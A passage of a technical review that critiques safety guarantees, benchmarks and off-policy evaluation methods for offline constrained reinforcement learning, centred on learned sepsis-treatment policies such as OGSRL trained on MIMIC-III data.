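any policy that meets the guardian limit keeps the patient inside the data support for all steps up to $H$, with probability at least $1-\delta-\beta$. Here $\beta$ is the permitted risk of leaving the region. The formula repeats the misplaced square, so it too asks for 13 records instead of 15,000.

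The proof adds the probabilities of two failures. The region may extend outside the support, with probability $\delta$, or the patient may leave the region, with probability $\beta$. The first probability is over datasets and the second is over patients. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the combined guarantee is 85%, but it is more informative to say that 95% of datasets would give a region inside the support, and a policy trained on one of them would keep at least 90% of patients in that region.

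The guardian limit can be stricter than it looks. Suppose the region leaves out 5% of the records. Over 18 blocks, the clinicians' patients were then outside it for an average of 0.9 blocks, nine times a limit of 0.1. The learned policy would have to keep patients in the region of typical conditions much more consistently than the clinicians did. For the clinicians' practice to meet the limit, the region could leave out at most 0.56% of records. The gap between $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha$ would have to be even smaller than that, which raises the number of independent records needed to at least 48,500.

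#### Discounting weakens the limit

OGSRL limits the discounted number of blocks spent outside the region, whereas the corollary concerns the chance of ever leaving it. Without discounting, the union bound connects the two. Yan and colleagues argue that a discount factor close enough to 1 preserves the connection, because the discounted sum also counts visits outside the region after step $H$, and these make up for the discount on earlier visits.

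A policy can meet a discounted cost limit of 0.1 even though more than 10% of patients leave the region. Suppose its only risk of leaving the region comes at step 18, with a probability of 11.5%, and the patient is discharged afterwards. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the discounted cost is $0.115 \times 0.99^{18} = 0.096$, which is below the limit. For any discount factor below 1, some policy passes in the same way. Setting the limit at $\beta\gamma^{H}$, or 0.083 in this example, fixes the problem.

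#### The step that Yan and colleagues call heuristic

The learner counts departures in its fitted model, but the guarantee is about real patients. To link the two, Yan and colleagues assume that the discounted count in the model is at least the true undiscounted count. They suggest keeping $H$ modest and $\gamma$ close to 1, and they acknowledge that the argument is heuristic.

The assumption would fail most seriously if the model predicted that patients on some treatment remain in familiar conditions when they actually deteriorate into rare ones. The learner would then count no departures, and the policy would look safe.

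A rigorous bound on the true risk of leaving the region seems possible, because until a patient first leaves, every prediction is for a pair inside the region, where the model should be accurate. Suppose that for every such pair, the model's probability of any event in the next block is within one percentage point of the truth. Over 18 steps, the true risk of leaving can then exceed the model's estimate by at most 18 percentage points, so an estimated risk of 10% would guarantee a true risk of at most 28%. To guarantee at most 11% from the same estimate, the model would have to be accurate to about 0.06 percentage points per step.

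### Theorem 2: estimated values are close to true ones

Theorem 2 bounds the difference between a policy's value in the fitted model and its true value. With rewards or costs of at most $r_{\max}$ per step, the difference is at most

$$\frac{\eta_N\sigma_{\max}}{1-\gamma} \;+\; \frac{r_{\max}(\gamma-\gamma^{H+2})}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,C\left(b^{\zeta}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N\,b^{2n+m}}}\right) \;+\; \frac{\gamma^{H+1}(2-\gamma)\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

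with probability at least $1-2\beta-4\delta$. The proof adds up the model's errors one step at a time. The first term covers errors in the estimated reward or cost, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest uncertainty of the estimate inside the region and $\eta_N$ scales it up to a safe margin. The second covers errors in the predicted next state. The third covers everything after step $H$, when the patient may be outside the region and the proof assumes the worst.

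#### The horizon term

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $H = 18$ and rewards of at most 1, the third term is about 8,300. No policy's value can exceed 100, so the bound holds for any model, even one that predicts nothing correctly. Yan and colleagues expect a strict guardian limit to make this term negligible, but neither the limit nor $\beta$ appears in it. A stricter limit helps only if it lets the designer choose a larger $H$. Bringing the term below 1 would require an $H$ of about 917 blocks, or five months in intensive care.

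A smaller discount factor shrinks the term quickly, but it also gives late departures from the region less weight, so the guardian limit has to be tighter. The next table uses $H = 18$ and a 10% risk of leaving the region.

| Discount factor | Highest possible value | Horizon term | Guardian limit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 8,344 | 0.083 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 158 | 0.040 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 15 | 0.015 |
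| 0.8 | 5 | 0.43 | 0.0018 |

Hospital stays end, so a proof for stays of fixed length could drop the horizon term altogether. The second term would remain.

#### The density term

The second term depends on how well the learner can estimate the probability of each next state. The theorem assumes the learner uses *kernel density estimation*, which estimates how common a point is from the number of records near it. The bandwidth $b$ sets what counts as near. Each record is a transition, made up of a state, an action and a next state, so it is a point in $2n+m$ dimensions. With $n = 13$ state features and $m = 2$ doses, that is 28 dimensions.

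Data in 28 dimensions are usually sparse. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1 and a neighbourhood spans half the range of every feature, which is already too wide to be informative about an individual patient. The neighbourhood covers $0.5^{28}$ of the space, or about four billionths. If the 18,923 stays each lasted 18 blocks, they would provide about 340,000 records, and if these were spread evenly, a neighbourhood would contain about a thousandth of a record on average. Real patients cluster, so actual coverage is better, but the theorem does not account for clustering.

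The two parts of the bracket express a trade-off, since a wide bandwidth blurs differences between patients and a narrow one leaves few records to count. The exponent $\zeta$ measures how smoothly the probabilities vary and is at most 1. With $\zeta = 1$, 340,000 records and $\delta = 0.05$, the best bandwidth is about 0.81 and the bracket is about 0.87. Halving the bracket would take about a billion ($2^{30}$) times as many records.

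The whole second term is then about $1{,}500\,C$ on a scale that ends at 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$, and about $17\,C$ on a scale that ends at 5 when $\gamma = 0.8$. The constant $C$ grows as the lowest data density in the support falls, because that density is its denominator. The proof also sums the error over all possible next states without multiplying by their volume, so the bound holds as printed only if the features are scaled so that the state space has a volume of at most 1.

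#### Patients who leave the region

The theorem accounts for patients who leave the region by lowering the confidence of its bound. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound holds with probability $1 - 0.2 - 0.2$, or 60%. But a policy's value is an average over all its patients, so if 10% of them leave the region, they always affect that average. The risk $\beta$ should therefore add to the error instead of reducing the confidence. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it could add up to $0.1 \times 100 = 10$ points.

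### Theorem 3: the policy is safe and nearly the best

The last result uses constraint tightening. The learner replaces each medical limit $\kappa_j$ with $\kappa_j - \bar\epsilon$ and finds a policy that meets the tighter limits to within $\epsilon_s$ in the fitted model. Let $\epsilon_k$ be the first two terms of Theorem 2 together and $\epsilon_H$ the horizon term. If

$$\bar\epsilon \ge \epsilon_s + \epsilon_k + \epsilon_H,$$

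the policy meets the real limits, and its reward is within $\epsilon_r + 2\epsilon_k + 2\epsilon_H$ of the best, with the same probability as in Theorem 2. Here $\epsilon_r$ is how far the policy falls short of the best one in the fitted model.

The preprint has no written proof, but the safety half of the guarantee has a short one. The policy's estimated cost is at most $\kappa_j - \bar\epsilon + \epsilon_s$, and its true cost is at most $\epsilon_k+\epsilon_H$ higher, so its true cost is at most $\kappa_j$. This argument takes "to within $\epsilon_s$" to mean that the estimated cost exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon_s$, which is presumably the intended meaning. The printed definition instead counts a policy as safe if the largest absolute difference between the limit and the estimated cost is *at least* $\epsilon_s$, so with a limit of 1, a policy with a cost of 5 would qualify.

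The reward half of the theorem compares the learned policy with the best policy that meets the medical limits, even if that best policy leaves the region. Suppose the best treatment for some patients is a dose that doctors never gave, with a value of 60, and the best recorded treatment has a value of 50. Even if the model and optimisation are perfect, so that every error term is zero, the learned policy falls short by 10. Under the theorem as printed, the shortfall would be zero. In their abstract, Yan and colleagues make a weaker claim that is easier to defend, that the policy comes close to the best one the data support.

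Tightening the limits also lowers reward, and the theorem includes this loss in $\epsilon_r$ without bounding it. Chen and colleagues bounded the same loss by assuming Slater's condition. OGSRL makes no such assumption, so the loss could be large, or no policy might satisfy the tightened limits. Yan and colleagues assume that each limit is at most the largest one-step cost. At the settings above, with costs of at most 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 18$, the tightened limit would therefore be below −8,000, which no policy can meet because costs are never negative.

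### The sepsis experiment

Yan and colleagues tested OGSRL on 18,923 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. The policy chooses continuous doses of fluid and vasopressor, and the reward is the reciprocal of the SOFA score. They trained it with constrained policy optimisation, an existing algorithm that improves a policy in small steps while keeping its estimated costs within set limits.

#### What changed between the theory and the test

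The polynomial problem becomes hard to solve with more than about 50,000 pairs, so the experiment used kernel density estimation for the guardian as well. A pair counts as inside if its estimated density is above a cut-off. A search sets the cut-off so that a chosen share of the records falls below it. This is a reasonable substitute, because the smallest region that holds a given share of the data is the one where the density exceeds some cut-off. But Theorem 1 doesn't cover the kernel density version.

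The method sets the cut-off using the same records that define the density, so each record counts as its own neighbour. In 15 dimensions, where other neighbours are scarce, this can make the estimated density much higher at recorded pairs than at new pairs from equally typical patients. Counting how many of the test patients' pairs fall outside the region would show how serious the effect is.

The experiment also used a different transition model, which predicted each next state from the most similar recorded cases (a *nearest-neighbour* method) instead of estimating densities in 28 dimensions.

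*Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* also relies on data density, in a method for taking patients off heart pumps. Its algorithm penalises state-action pairs where data are sparse instead of limiting how often the policy visits them. The algorithm earned 28% more reward than other offline methods on real and synthetic data. The evaluation also used a learned model of the patient.

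#### What the policy could observe

The 13 state features are mechanical ventilation, the Glasgow Coma Scale, three measures of breathing and blood oxygen, oxygen saturation, bilirubin, urine output over four hours, total urine output, total fluid, age, sex and whether the stay is a readmission. Yan and colleagues kept the time-varying measurements that correlated with the SOFA score.

Blood pressure is missing from the list, although raising it is the main reason to give a vasopressor. The policy must therefore choose a vasopressor dose without the reading doctors use to choose it. The learner treats two patients with the same 13 features as identical, even if their blood pressures are very different. The doctors gave more of the drug to the one with low pressure, who was also more likely to die. This is the confounding problem from the first section, and the guardian can't detect it because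 both patients are well inside the region.

Because the reward is the reciprocal of the score, a score of 1 or more earns at most 1 per block, or 20 over the 20 blocks of a simulated trajectory. Yet the clinicians' average total was 73.5, so the reward must have been rescaled or set very high for a score of zero, where the reciprocal is infinite. The reciprocal also gives more reward for improving patients who are nearly well. Improving a score from 2 to 1 adds 0.5 per block, while improving it from 12 to 11 adds less than 0.008. A policy can therefore earn much more reward without doing much for the sickest patients.

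#### Results with and without the guardian

The experiment compared four learning methods, each with and without the guardian. Two are versions of conservative Q-learning, which learns directly from the records. The other two learn by trial and error in the nearest-neighbour simulator, one with the medical limits and one without. The second-to-last row shows the full OGSRL method.

| Method | Guardian | Agreement with clinicians | Average reward | Estimated mortality |
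|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | No | 78.9% | 93.3 | 4.86% |
| | Yes | 90.9% | 110.3 | 5.53% |
| Conservative Q-learning, second version | No | 82.7% | 87.6 | 4.81% |
| | Yes | 82.7% | 108.4 | 5.17% |
| Simulator, no medical limits | No | 0.004% | 7.4 | None |
| | Yes | 57.1% | 112.3 | 2.32% |
| Simulator, medical limits | No | 0.004% | 7.7 | None |
| | Yes | 54.9% | 111.0 | 1.38% |
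| Clinicians | | | 73.5 | 6.32% |

The headline results compare OGSRL with the clinicians. Estimated mortality was 78% lower and reward 51% higher.

The guardian made the largest difference to the methods trained in the simulator. Without it, their trajectories were too unstable to yield a mortality estimate. The policy without medical limits changed the fluid dose by an average of 167,000 units from one block to the next, compared with 648 for clinicians. If the units are millilitres, as the clinicians' figure suggests, that is 167 litres. Some limit on the dose was clearly necessary, but a plain ceiling at the highest recorded dose would also have ruled out such recommendations. The experiment doesn't test such a ceiling, so it can't show how much the guardian adds beyond this simpler rule.

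Conservative Q-learning gives a fairer test because it already discourages unfamiliar actions. Adding the guardian raised its reward by 18% in one version and 24% in the other. Estimated mortality rose slightly in both, by about one standard deviation, which could be chance. These two results contradict Yan and colleagues' claim that guardian methods do better on every measure.

In three of the four methods, the guardian also differs from the one in the theorems. Conservative Q-learning gives pairs outside the region a large negative value, and the simulator method without medical limits subtracts a large penalty from the reward. Only the full method limits the expected number of departures from the region.

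The evidence that policies stay near the data is mostly visual. Yan and colleagues projected the patients' states onto two dimensions with t-SNE, which keeps similar points together. The guarded policies' states overlapped with the recorded ones much more than the unguarded policies' states did. But t-SNE distorts distances, and the plots don't show how many trajectories leave the region, the quantity that Corollary 1 bounds.

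#### Oxygen, urine and agreement with doctors

The full method had 49.8% fewer states with low oxygen than the clinicians and 19.6% fewer with low urine output. The medical limits may explain little of this. Without those limits, the guarded simulator method still cut low urine output by 19.0%. Guarded conservative Q-learning had no oxygen limit but cut low oxygen by 59.4%. Conservative Q-learning made low urine output more common, with or without the guardian. Yan and colleagues suggest that urine output responds slowly to treatment and that methods without a model of the patient miss delayed effects. All these figures are relative to the clinicians, so we can't tell from them whether the average cost met its limit.

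A recommendation agrees with clinicians if its pair of doses lies within a set distance of the recorded pair. The result depends on how the two doses are scaled. If fluid is in millilitres and vasopressor in µg/kg/min, a vasopressor difference of 0.5, which is most of the usual range, counts the same as half a millilitre of fluid, so the measure would reflect fluid almost entirely.

Another measure, the appropriate intensification rate, is the share of blocks with low oxygen or low urine output in which the policy increases treatment. The full method's rate was 44.8%. The unguarded policy with medical limits had the highest rate, 49.6%, but it changed fluid doses by 49,200 units per block. The measure counts any increase as appropriate, however extreme, and more fluid can worsen breathing in a patient whose lungs are already full of it.

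#### Where the mortality estimate comes from

No patient received the recommended treatment. Yan and colleagues estimated mortality by simulation. They started from the conditions of real test patients, let the policy choose the doses, predicted each next state from similar past cases and counted the simulated patients who died. The estimated mortality of 1.38% is the average of five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.48 points.

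Training and evaluation used the same kind of simulator. If it overestimates the benefit of a treatment, training steers the policy towards that treatment and the evaluation then makes the treatment look effective. The full method disagreed with the doctors in 45% of blocks, and for those blocks the estimate relies entirely on the simulator.

A death counts only if it happens before the simulation ends, so a policy that postponed deaths past that point would appear to prevent them. This cutoff may be one reason the clinicians' estimated mortality, 6.32%, is well below the death rates in other studies of sepsis patients from the same database (about 10% for Fatemi and colleagues and 21% for Gottesman and colleagues).

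## How is a learned policy checked against its constraints?

Robotics and driving researchers can run a learned policy in a simulator and count the constraint violations. Yan and colleagues couldn't treat patients with their policy, so they had to estimate its death rate. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) applies one method to both kinds of problem. It tests the policy directly on simulated walking robots, but for sepsis it reports how often the policy agrees with clinicians, along with indirect measures of quality and safety.

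### Running the policy in a simulator

The usual benchmark is DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It has 38 tasks in three simulators. Safety-Gymnasium has 21, in which robots avoid hazards or keep to a speed limit. Bullet-Safety-Gym has eight similar tasks with shorter episodes, and MetaDrive has nine driving tasks in which collisions and leaving the road incur costs. To make the datasets, Liu and colleagues trained policies by trial and error under many cost limits and recorded more than 75,000 trajectories.

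An offline method learns from these records alone. The finished policy then runs in the simulator, typically for 20 episodes in each of several training runs, and gets two scores:

$$\text{normalised reward} = \frac{R_\pi - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}, \qquad \text{normalised cost} = \frac{C_\pi}{\kappa}.$$

Here $R_\pi$ and $C_\pi$ are the policy's average total reward and cost per episode, and $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest recorded total rewards. A policy passes if its normalised cost is at most 1. Its normalised reward is negative if $R_\pi$ is below $R_{\min}$.

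The original protocol tests each method at three cost limits and averages the scores, which can hide a violation. A policy with costs of 30, 36 and 40 under limits of 20, 40 and 80 gets scores of 1.5, 0.9 and 0.5 (cost divided by limit). The average of 0.97 is a pass, although the policy exceeded the strictest limit by 50%.

In the first results, imitating only the safe trajectories was among the safest methods. Its average cost was 0.60 on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 0.84 on the Bullet tasks, but it failed on the driving tasks, where its cost was 1.2. Constraints-penalised Q-learning had a cost of 9.66 on one car task. On the driving tasks it had almost no cost but earned less reward than the worst recorded trajectory. Liu and colleagues attribute this to errors in the estimated cost, which can make the penalty far too weak or far too strong.

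Another test relabelled some dangerous trajectories as safe and rewarding to see how the methods handled bad data. Several performed much worse. Hospital records with missing low-oxygen readings could mislead a learner in the same way.

### The newest scores

The next table gives the average reward, then the average cost, for each simulator. An *expected-cost* method limits average cost, and a *feasible-region* method tries to keep the policy in states from which it can stay safe. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) chooses actions to match a target reward and cost. RCDT is Bai and colleagues' extension of CDT. TraC learns to imitate good trajectories and avoid bad ones.

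| Results from | Method | Type | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet | MetaDrive | Tasks over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | CDT | Expected cost | 0.55, 1.09 | 0.61, 0.77 | 0.40, 0.95 | 11 of 34 |
| | TraC | Expected cost | 0.46, 0.93 | 0.61, 0.56 | 0.53, 0.54 | 4 of 34 |
| | RCDT | Expected cost | 0.59, 0.95 | 0.63, 0.68 | 0.69, 0.71 | 5 of 34 |
| | FISOR | Feasible region | 0.42, 3.81 | 0.39, 0.03 | 0.36, 0.08 | 6 of 34 |
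| Keswani and colleagues | CDT | Expected cost | 0.61, 3.65 | 0.63, 2.09 | 0.25, 1.45 | 16 of 26 |
| | Latent safety-constrained | Expected cost | 0.49, 1.29 | 0.43, 0.32 | 0.59, 1.22 | 11 of 26 |
| | FISOR | Feasible region | 0.33, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.10 | 0.36, 0.25 | 0 of 26 |
| | FOCAL | Feasible region | 0.47, 0.39 | 0.54, 0.17 | 0.35, 0.70 | 0 of 26 |
| *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* | CDT | Expected cost | | 0.73, 1.41 | 0.44, 1.18 | 11 of 17 |
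| | Latent safety-constrained | Expected cost | | 0.50, 0.88 | 0.71, 1.09 | 8 of 17 |
| | FISOR | Feasible region | | 0.43, 0.17 | 0.40, 0.38 | 1 of 17 |
| | Monotone Viability Learning | Feasible region | | 0.56, 0.04 | 0.58, 0.03 | 0 of 17 |

Scores are comparable only within one paper, because the three papers use different limits. Bai and colleagues average scores over limits of 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 for the other simulators. Keswani and colleagues use a limit of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere. The November 2026 paper on Monotone Viability Learning uses 10 throughout.

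FISOR's results on a drone task show how much the reported cost depends on the cost limits. Keswani and colleagues' table gives a cost of 0.55, which at a limit of 5 means an average cost of 2.75 per episode. Dividing 2.75 by limits of 10, 20 and 40 and averaging the results gives 0.16, the cost in Bai and colleagues' table. Both tables also give FISOR a reward of 0.30, so the two costs probably describe the same behaviour.

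The results also depend on the choice of tasks. FISOR had costs of 10 to 18 times the limit on the four Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which a robot must drive in circles. Keswani and colleagues' 26 tasks include none of these four. FOCAL estimates hazards the same way FISOR does, so the circle tasks would be a useful test of FOCAL.

None of the three papers compares RCDT with FOCAL or Monotone Viability Learning, so we can't tell which method is best. In Bai and colleagues' comparison, RCDT earned the most reward of the four methods in the table. Its average cost was below 1 in every simulator, but it exceeded the limit on five tasks, with costs of up to 2.46.

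Averaging over training runs can also hide violations. On one car task, FOCAL's cost averaged 0.65 across three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.10. Since costs can't be negative, two of the runs must have had costs close to zero and the third a cost of about 1.9, almost twice the permitted cost. The task still counts as a pass because the average is below the limit.

Even an average well below the limit doesn't show that a policy satisfies a state-wise constraint, as Keswani and colleagues note about their own results. Monotone Viability Learning's average cost of 0.04 on the Bullet tasks means an average of 0.4 unsafe steps per episode if each unsafe step costs 1. That could be one unsafe step in 40% of episodes or 40 unsafe steps in 1% of them, and a state-wise constraint allows neither.

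DSRL's data also differ from hospital records because they include trajectories from policies trained to be both safe and effective, which no hospital has. When Bai and colleagues removed the 40% of trajectories with the highest reward from a hopping-robot dataset, RCDT's reward fell from 0.80 to 0.46 and its cost rose from 0.45 to 0.74. Real datasets may also contain too few violations, because people step in before an accident happens. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, a language model writes a cost function from a description of the danger, and the method checks it against at most 100 known unsafe steps.

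### Estimating a cost from old records

In medicine, researchers have to use *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates what a policy would have cost from records of other people's decisions. *Importance sampling* does this by reweighting the recorded stays. If $C_i$ is the total cost of stay $i$, the estimate is

$$\widehat{V}_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, C_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t=0}^{17} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

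The weight $w_i$ is how many times more likely the stay's decisions are under the new policy than under the clinicians' policy. If the weights are exact and the clinicians sometimes chose each dose that the new policy might choose, the estimate is correct on average.

It can still be useless in practice. Take a policy that always recommends a single dose pair in each state, and suppose clinicians chose that pair half the time. A stay has a non-zero weight only if the clinicians followed the policy in all 18 blocks. Of Yan and colleagues' 18,923 stays, the expected number that match is

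$$18{,}923 \times 0.5^{18} \approx 0.07.$$

There is a 93% chance that no stay matches, in which case the estimated cost is zero however dangerous the policy is. If one stay matches, its weight is $2^{18} = 262{,}144$, so a single unsafe block in it would give an estimate of about 14 unsafe blocks per patient. If agreement in each block were 90%, about 2,840 stays would match.

A cost in the third block depends only on the first three decisions, so a step-by-step version of the formula can use about 2,365 stays for that block even with 50% agreement. Yu and Huang (2023) describe this version in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* and explain that the variance is worst when the policies differ a lot and the stay is long. Their data use one-hour steps, so three days of treatment contain 72 decisions. Even 90% agreement would leave only about 10 matching stays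 out of 18,923.

*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$, so the estimate can't exceed the highest recorded cost. The estimate is biased, but the bias disappears as the data grow. With only one matching stay, the estimate is that patient's cost.

The *effective sample size* shows how many stays are really contributing:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

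If 100 stays each have a weight of 1 and another has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about 4. The weights depend on estimates of how likely clinicians were to choose each recorded action. Underestimating each of these probabilities by 10% makes the weight of an 18-step stay 6.7 times as large as it should be.

#### A policy that can be evaluated

Lee, Tang and colleagues made their policy easier to evaluate by keeping it close to clinicians' practice. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (2025), they studied when to give drugs that remove excess fluid through the kidneys, a yes-or-no decision made once a day for at most eight days. In 36 of the 60 patient states, the policy leaves the decision to the clinician because the choice seems to matter little. It recommends what most clinicians did in 22 states and goes against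 the majority in the other two.

The effective sample size was 3,168 out of 6,805 test stays. The policy's estimated death rate was 5.7%, compared with 6.2% for clinicians, and the 95% interval for the reduction ran from −0.03 to 1.05 percentage points. When Lee and colleagues no longer let the policy defer to clinicians, no version reached an effective sample size of 10% of the validation data, so they couldn't evaluate any version. A policy that differs a lot from current practice might be much better or much worse, and it would be hard to tell which using importance sampling.

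#### Fitted and model-based evaluation

*Fitted Q-evaluation* avoids multiplying weights. It trains a function to predict future cost by repeatedly fitting it to the target

$$c + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,Q_c(s', a').$$

This method resembles the learning rule from the first section, but it averages over the actions that the policy would take instead of choosing the best one. A stay that agrees with the policy for only two blocks still provides useful records. However, the estimate depends on the assumptions about function families described earlier, and the function can only extrapolate the cost of any dose that clinicians never gave.

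*Model-based evaluation* fits a model of how patients respond, then runs the policy in it. *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) scores sepsis policies with 50 simulated runs from the starting conditions of patients left out of training. More runs would reduce the random error but not the error in the model, which can be large. In the first section's toy example, the estimated cost was 1.48 and the true cost 3.33. Yan and colleagues' mortality estimate has the same weakness.

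*Doubly robust* estimators start with a predicted cost and use importance weights to correct it. For a single decision, the estimate is

$$\widehat{V}_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\widehat{c}(s_i, \pi) + \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_\beta(a_i \mid s_i)}\big(c_i - \widehat{c}(s_i, a_i)\big)\right],$$

where $\widehat{c}$ is the predicted cost. If the prediction for a recommended dose is 0.2, but the half of patients who received it had an average cost of 0.3, the correction is $0.5 \times 2 \times 0.1 = 0.1$ and the estimate becomes 0.3. The method is right on average if the weights are right, even when the prediction is wrong. Over 18 blocks, however, the corrections use the same multiplied weights as importance sampling, so a poor prediction brings back most of the variance.

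### How much the evaluation method matters

Recent clinical studies use the same techniques, but mostly to estimate survival or organ function rather than cost against a limit. Their conclusions can change with the choice of estimator. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) uses 500 sepsis stays to compare always giving intravenous fluid with never giving it, with lower scores being better.

| Estimator | Always give fluid | Never give fluid |
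|---|---|---|
| DRL | 66.3 (63.8 to 68.8) | 67.2 (62.4 to 71.9) |
| LURE | 62.1 (60.2 to 64.0) | 68.6 (67.0 to 70.2) |

The DRL estimator shows no clear difference, while LURE, the paper's proposed estimator, clearly favours giving fluid. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which account for sampling error but not for errors in the estimator's assumptions, so a narrow interval doesn't make LURE's estimate more trustworthy.

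The reward used for evaluation can matter just as much. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, studied ventilator settings for patients with severe COVID-19. They trained 69,120 models on 1,118 admissions and made a restricted and an unrestricted policy from each. Of the 138,240 policies, 17,182 scored well. When they changed the balance between short-term goals, such as blood oxygen, and final outcomes, such as death, 44% of these high-scoring policies were suboptimal.

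*Position* (2024) reports that random treatment can beat learned policies, depending on the reward and the evaluation method. This is a good reason to include a random policy in any comparison, and it means that beating the clinicians' estimated score isn't strong evidence on its own.

Using several estimators is a sensible precaution. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, the learned policy scored higher than clinicians under weighted importance sampling, fitted Q-evaluation and a doubly robust estimator. This agreement makes it less likely that the result depends on the choice of estimator. But all three use the same records, so they can share an error that comes from the records.

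### Accepting a policy only if it passes a test

A point estimate below the limit isn't enough to show that a policy meets its constraint, because the true cost could be higher. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2019) proposes a stricter approach, called *Seldonian*. The algorithm uses part of the data to choose a candidate policy and the rest to calculate an upper bound on that policy's cost. It returns the policy only if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise reports that it found no solution.

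With Hoeffding's inequality, the test is

$$\widehat{V}_c + b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} \le \kappa,$$

where $b$ is the largest value that one patient can contribute to the estimate. Suppose 5,000 patients had actually received the policy's treatment and each had between 0 and 18 unsafe blocks. With $\delta = 0.05$ the margin is 0.31, so under a limit of one unsafe block the policy passes if its measured average is at most 0.69.

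Old records make the test much harder to pass, because each cost must be multiplied by an importance weight. Even if the policy is never more than 1.1 times as likely as the clinicians to choose any dose, a weight can reach $1.1^{18} \approx 5.6$. The margin is then 1.7, which is more than the limit itself, so no policy could pass. If the ratio is at most 1.05, the margin is 0.75 and a policy passes if its estimated average is at most 0.25. Tighter inequalities than Hoeffding's can help, but policies that stay very close to the clinicians' choices are still more likely to pass.

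Under the guarantee, the algorithm has at most a probability $\delta$ of returning a policy that breaks the limit. This probability is over all runs, including those that return nothing, so with $\delta = 0.05$, fewer than 95% of the returned policies may be safe. If every candidate is unsafe, the algorithm will usually return nothing, but every policy it does return will be unsafe.

Testing many candidates on the same data also weakens the guarantee. If all of Roggeveen and colleagues' 138,240 policies were just over some cost limit, and each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 6,900 would pass. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of candidates restores the guarantee but requires a larger margin. For 20 candidates, the margin in the example rises from 0.31 to 0.44.

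#### What zero violations prove

Suppose 300 patients receive a policy's treatment and none enters an unsafe state. If the true risk per patient were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$. That chance is 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%,$$

so the data can't rule out a risk of about 1% with 95% confidence. This is known as the *rule of three*, because the bound is roughly $3/n$. Ruling out a risk of 0.1% takes about 3,000 patients without a violation, and no number of patients can prove that the risk is zero.

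The same rule applies to simulators. A policy with no violations in DSRL's usual 60 test episodes could still violate its constraints in about 5% of episodes. Likewise, a cost function that correctly flags 100 known unsafe steps could still miss about 3% of similar ones.

### Costs that no amount of data can determine

Every calculation so far ignores the confounding described in the first section, which can leave a policy's cost undetermined even with unlimited records.

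For example, a hospital has many patients whose records look the same. Doctors gave half of them a vasopressor, and 40% of those patients later entered an unsafe state, compared with 10% of the others. A learned policy would give the drug to everyone. Importance sampling, fitted evaluation and a fitted model would all estimate that 40% of patients would enter the unsafe state under this policy.

But the doctors may have seen at the bedside which patients were sicker and given the drug to them. If the drug has no effect on the risk, 25% of patients would enter the unsafe state under either policy. The records would look the same in both cases, so collecting more of them wouldn't settle the question. We know only that the treated half contributes 20 percentage points. The untreated half could contribute anything from 0 to 50, so the true figure is between 20% and 70%.

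*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) gives a realistic case in which the standard check can miss an unsafe policy. The check measures how closely the policy's doses match the recorded ones. Guidelines tell doctors to increase vasopressors when blood pressure stays low, but doctors often withdraw the drugs when a patient moves to comfort care. The records don't label these decisions. Across studies, the share of intensive care deaths that followed withdrawal of life support ranges from 0% to 84%. A policy trained on such records could learn to withdraw vasopressors from patients whom doctors are still trying to save. The check doesn't detect this because copying the withdrawals improves the match.

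#### Bounding the effect of hidden factors

A *sensitivity analysis* replaces the single estimate with a range. It assumes that hidden factors can multiply or divide the odds of receiving a treatment by at most $\Gamma$. With $\Gamma = 2$, the 50% chance of getting the vasopressor could have been between 33% and 67%, depending on what the doctor saw.

Let $q$ be the share of untreated patients who would have entered the unsafe state if they had received the drug. Under the assumption, $q$ lies between $0.4/\Gamma$ and $0.4\,\Gamma$, and $1-q$ lies between $0.6/\Gamma$ and $0.6\,\Gamma$. The policy's true rate is $0.2 + 0.5q$.

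| Largest effect of hidden factors on the odds, $\Gamma$ | Share of patients in the unsafe state if all get the drug |
|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden factors) | 40% |
| 1.5 | 33% to 50% |
| 2 | 30% to 55% |
| 4 | 25% to 63% |
| No limit | 20% to 70% |

A hospital could then require the top of the range to be within the limit. With a limit of 50%, this policy would pass if $\Gamma$ is at most 1.5. Clinicians can't determine $\Gamma$ from the data, so they have to judge how much they know that isn't in the records.

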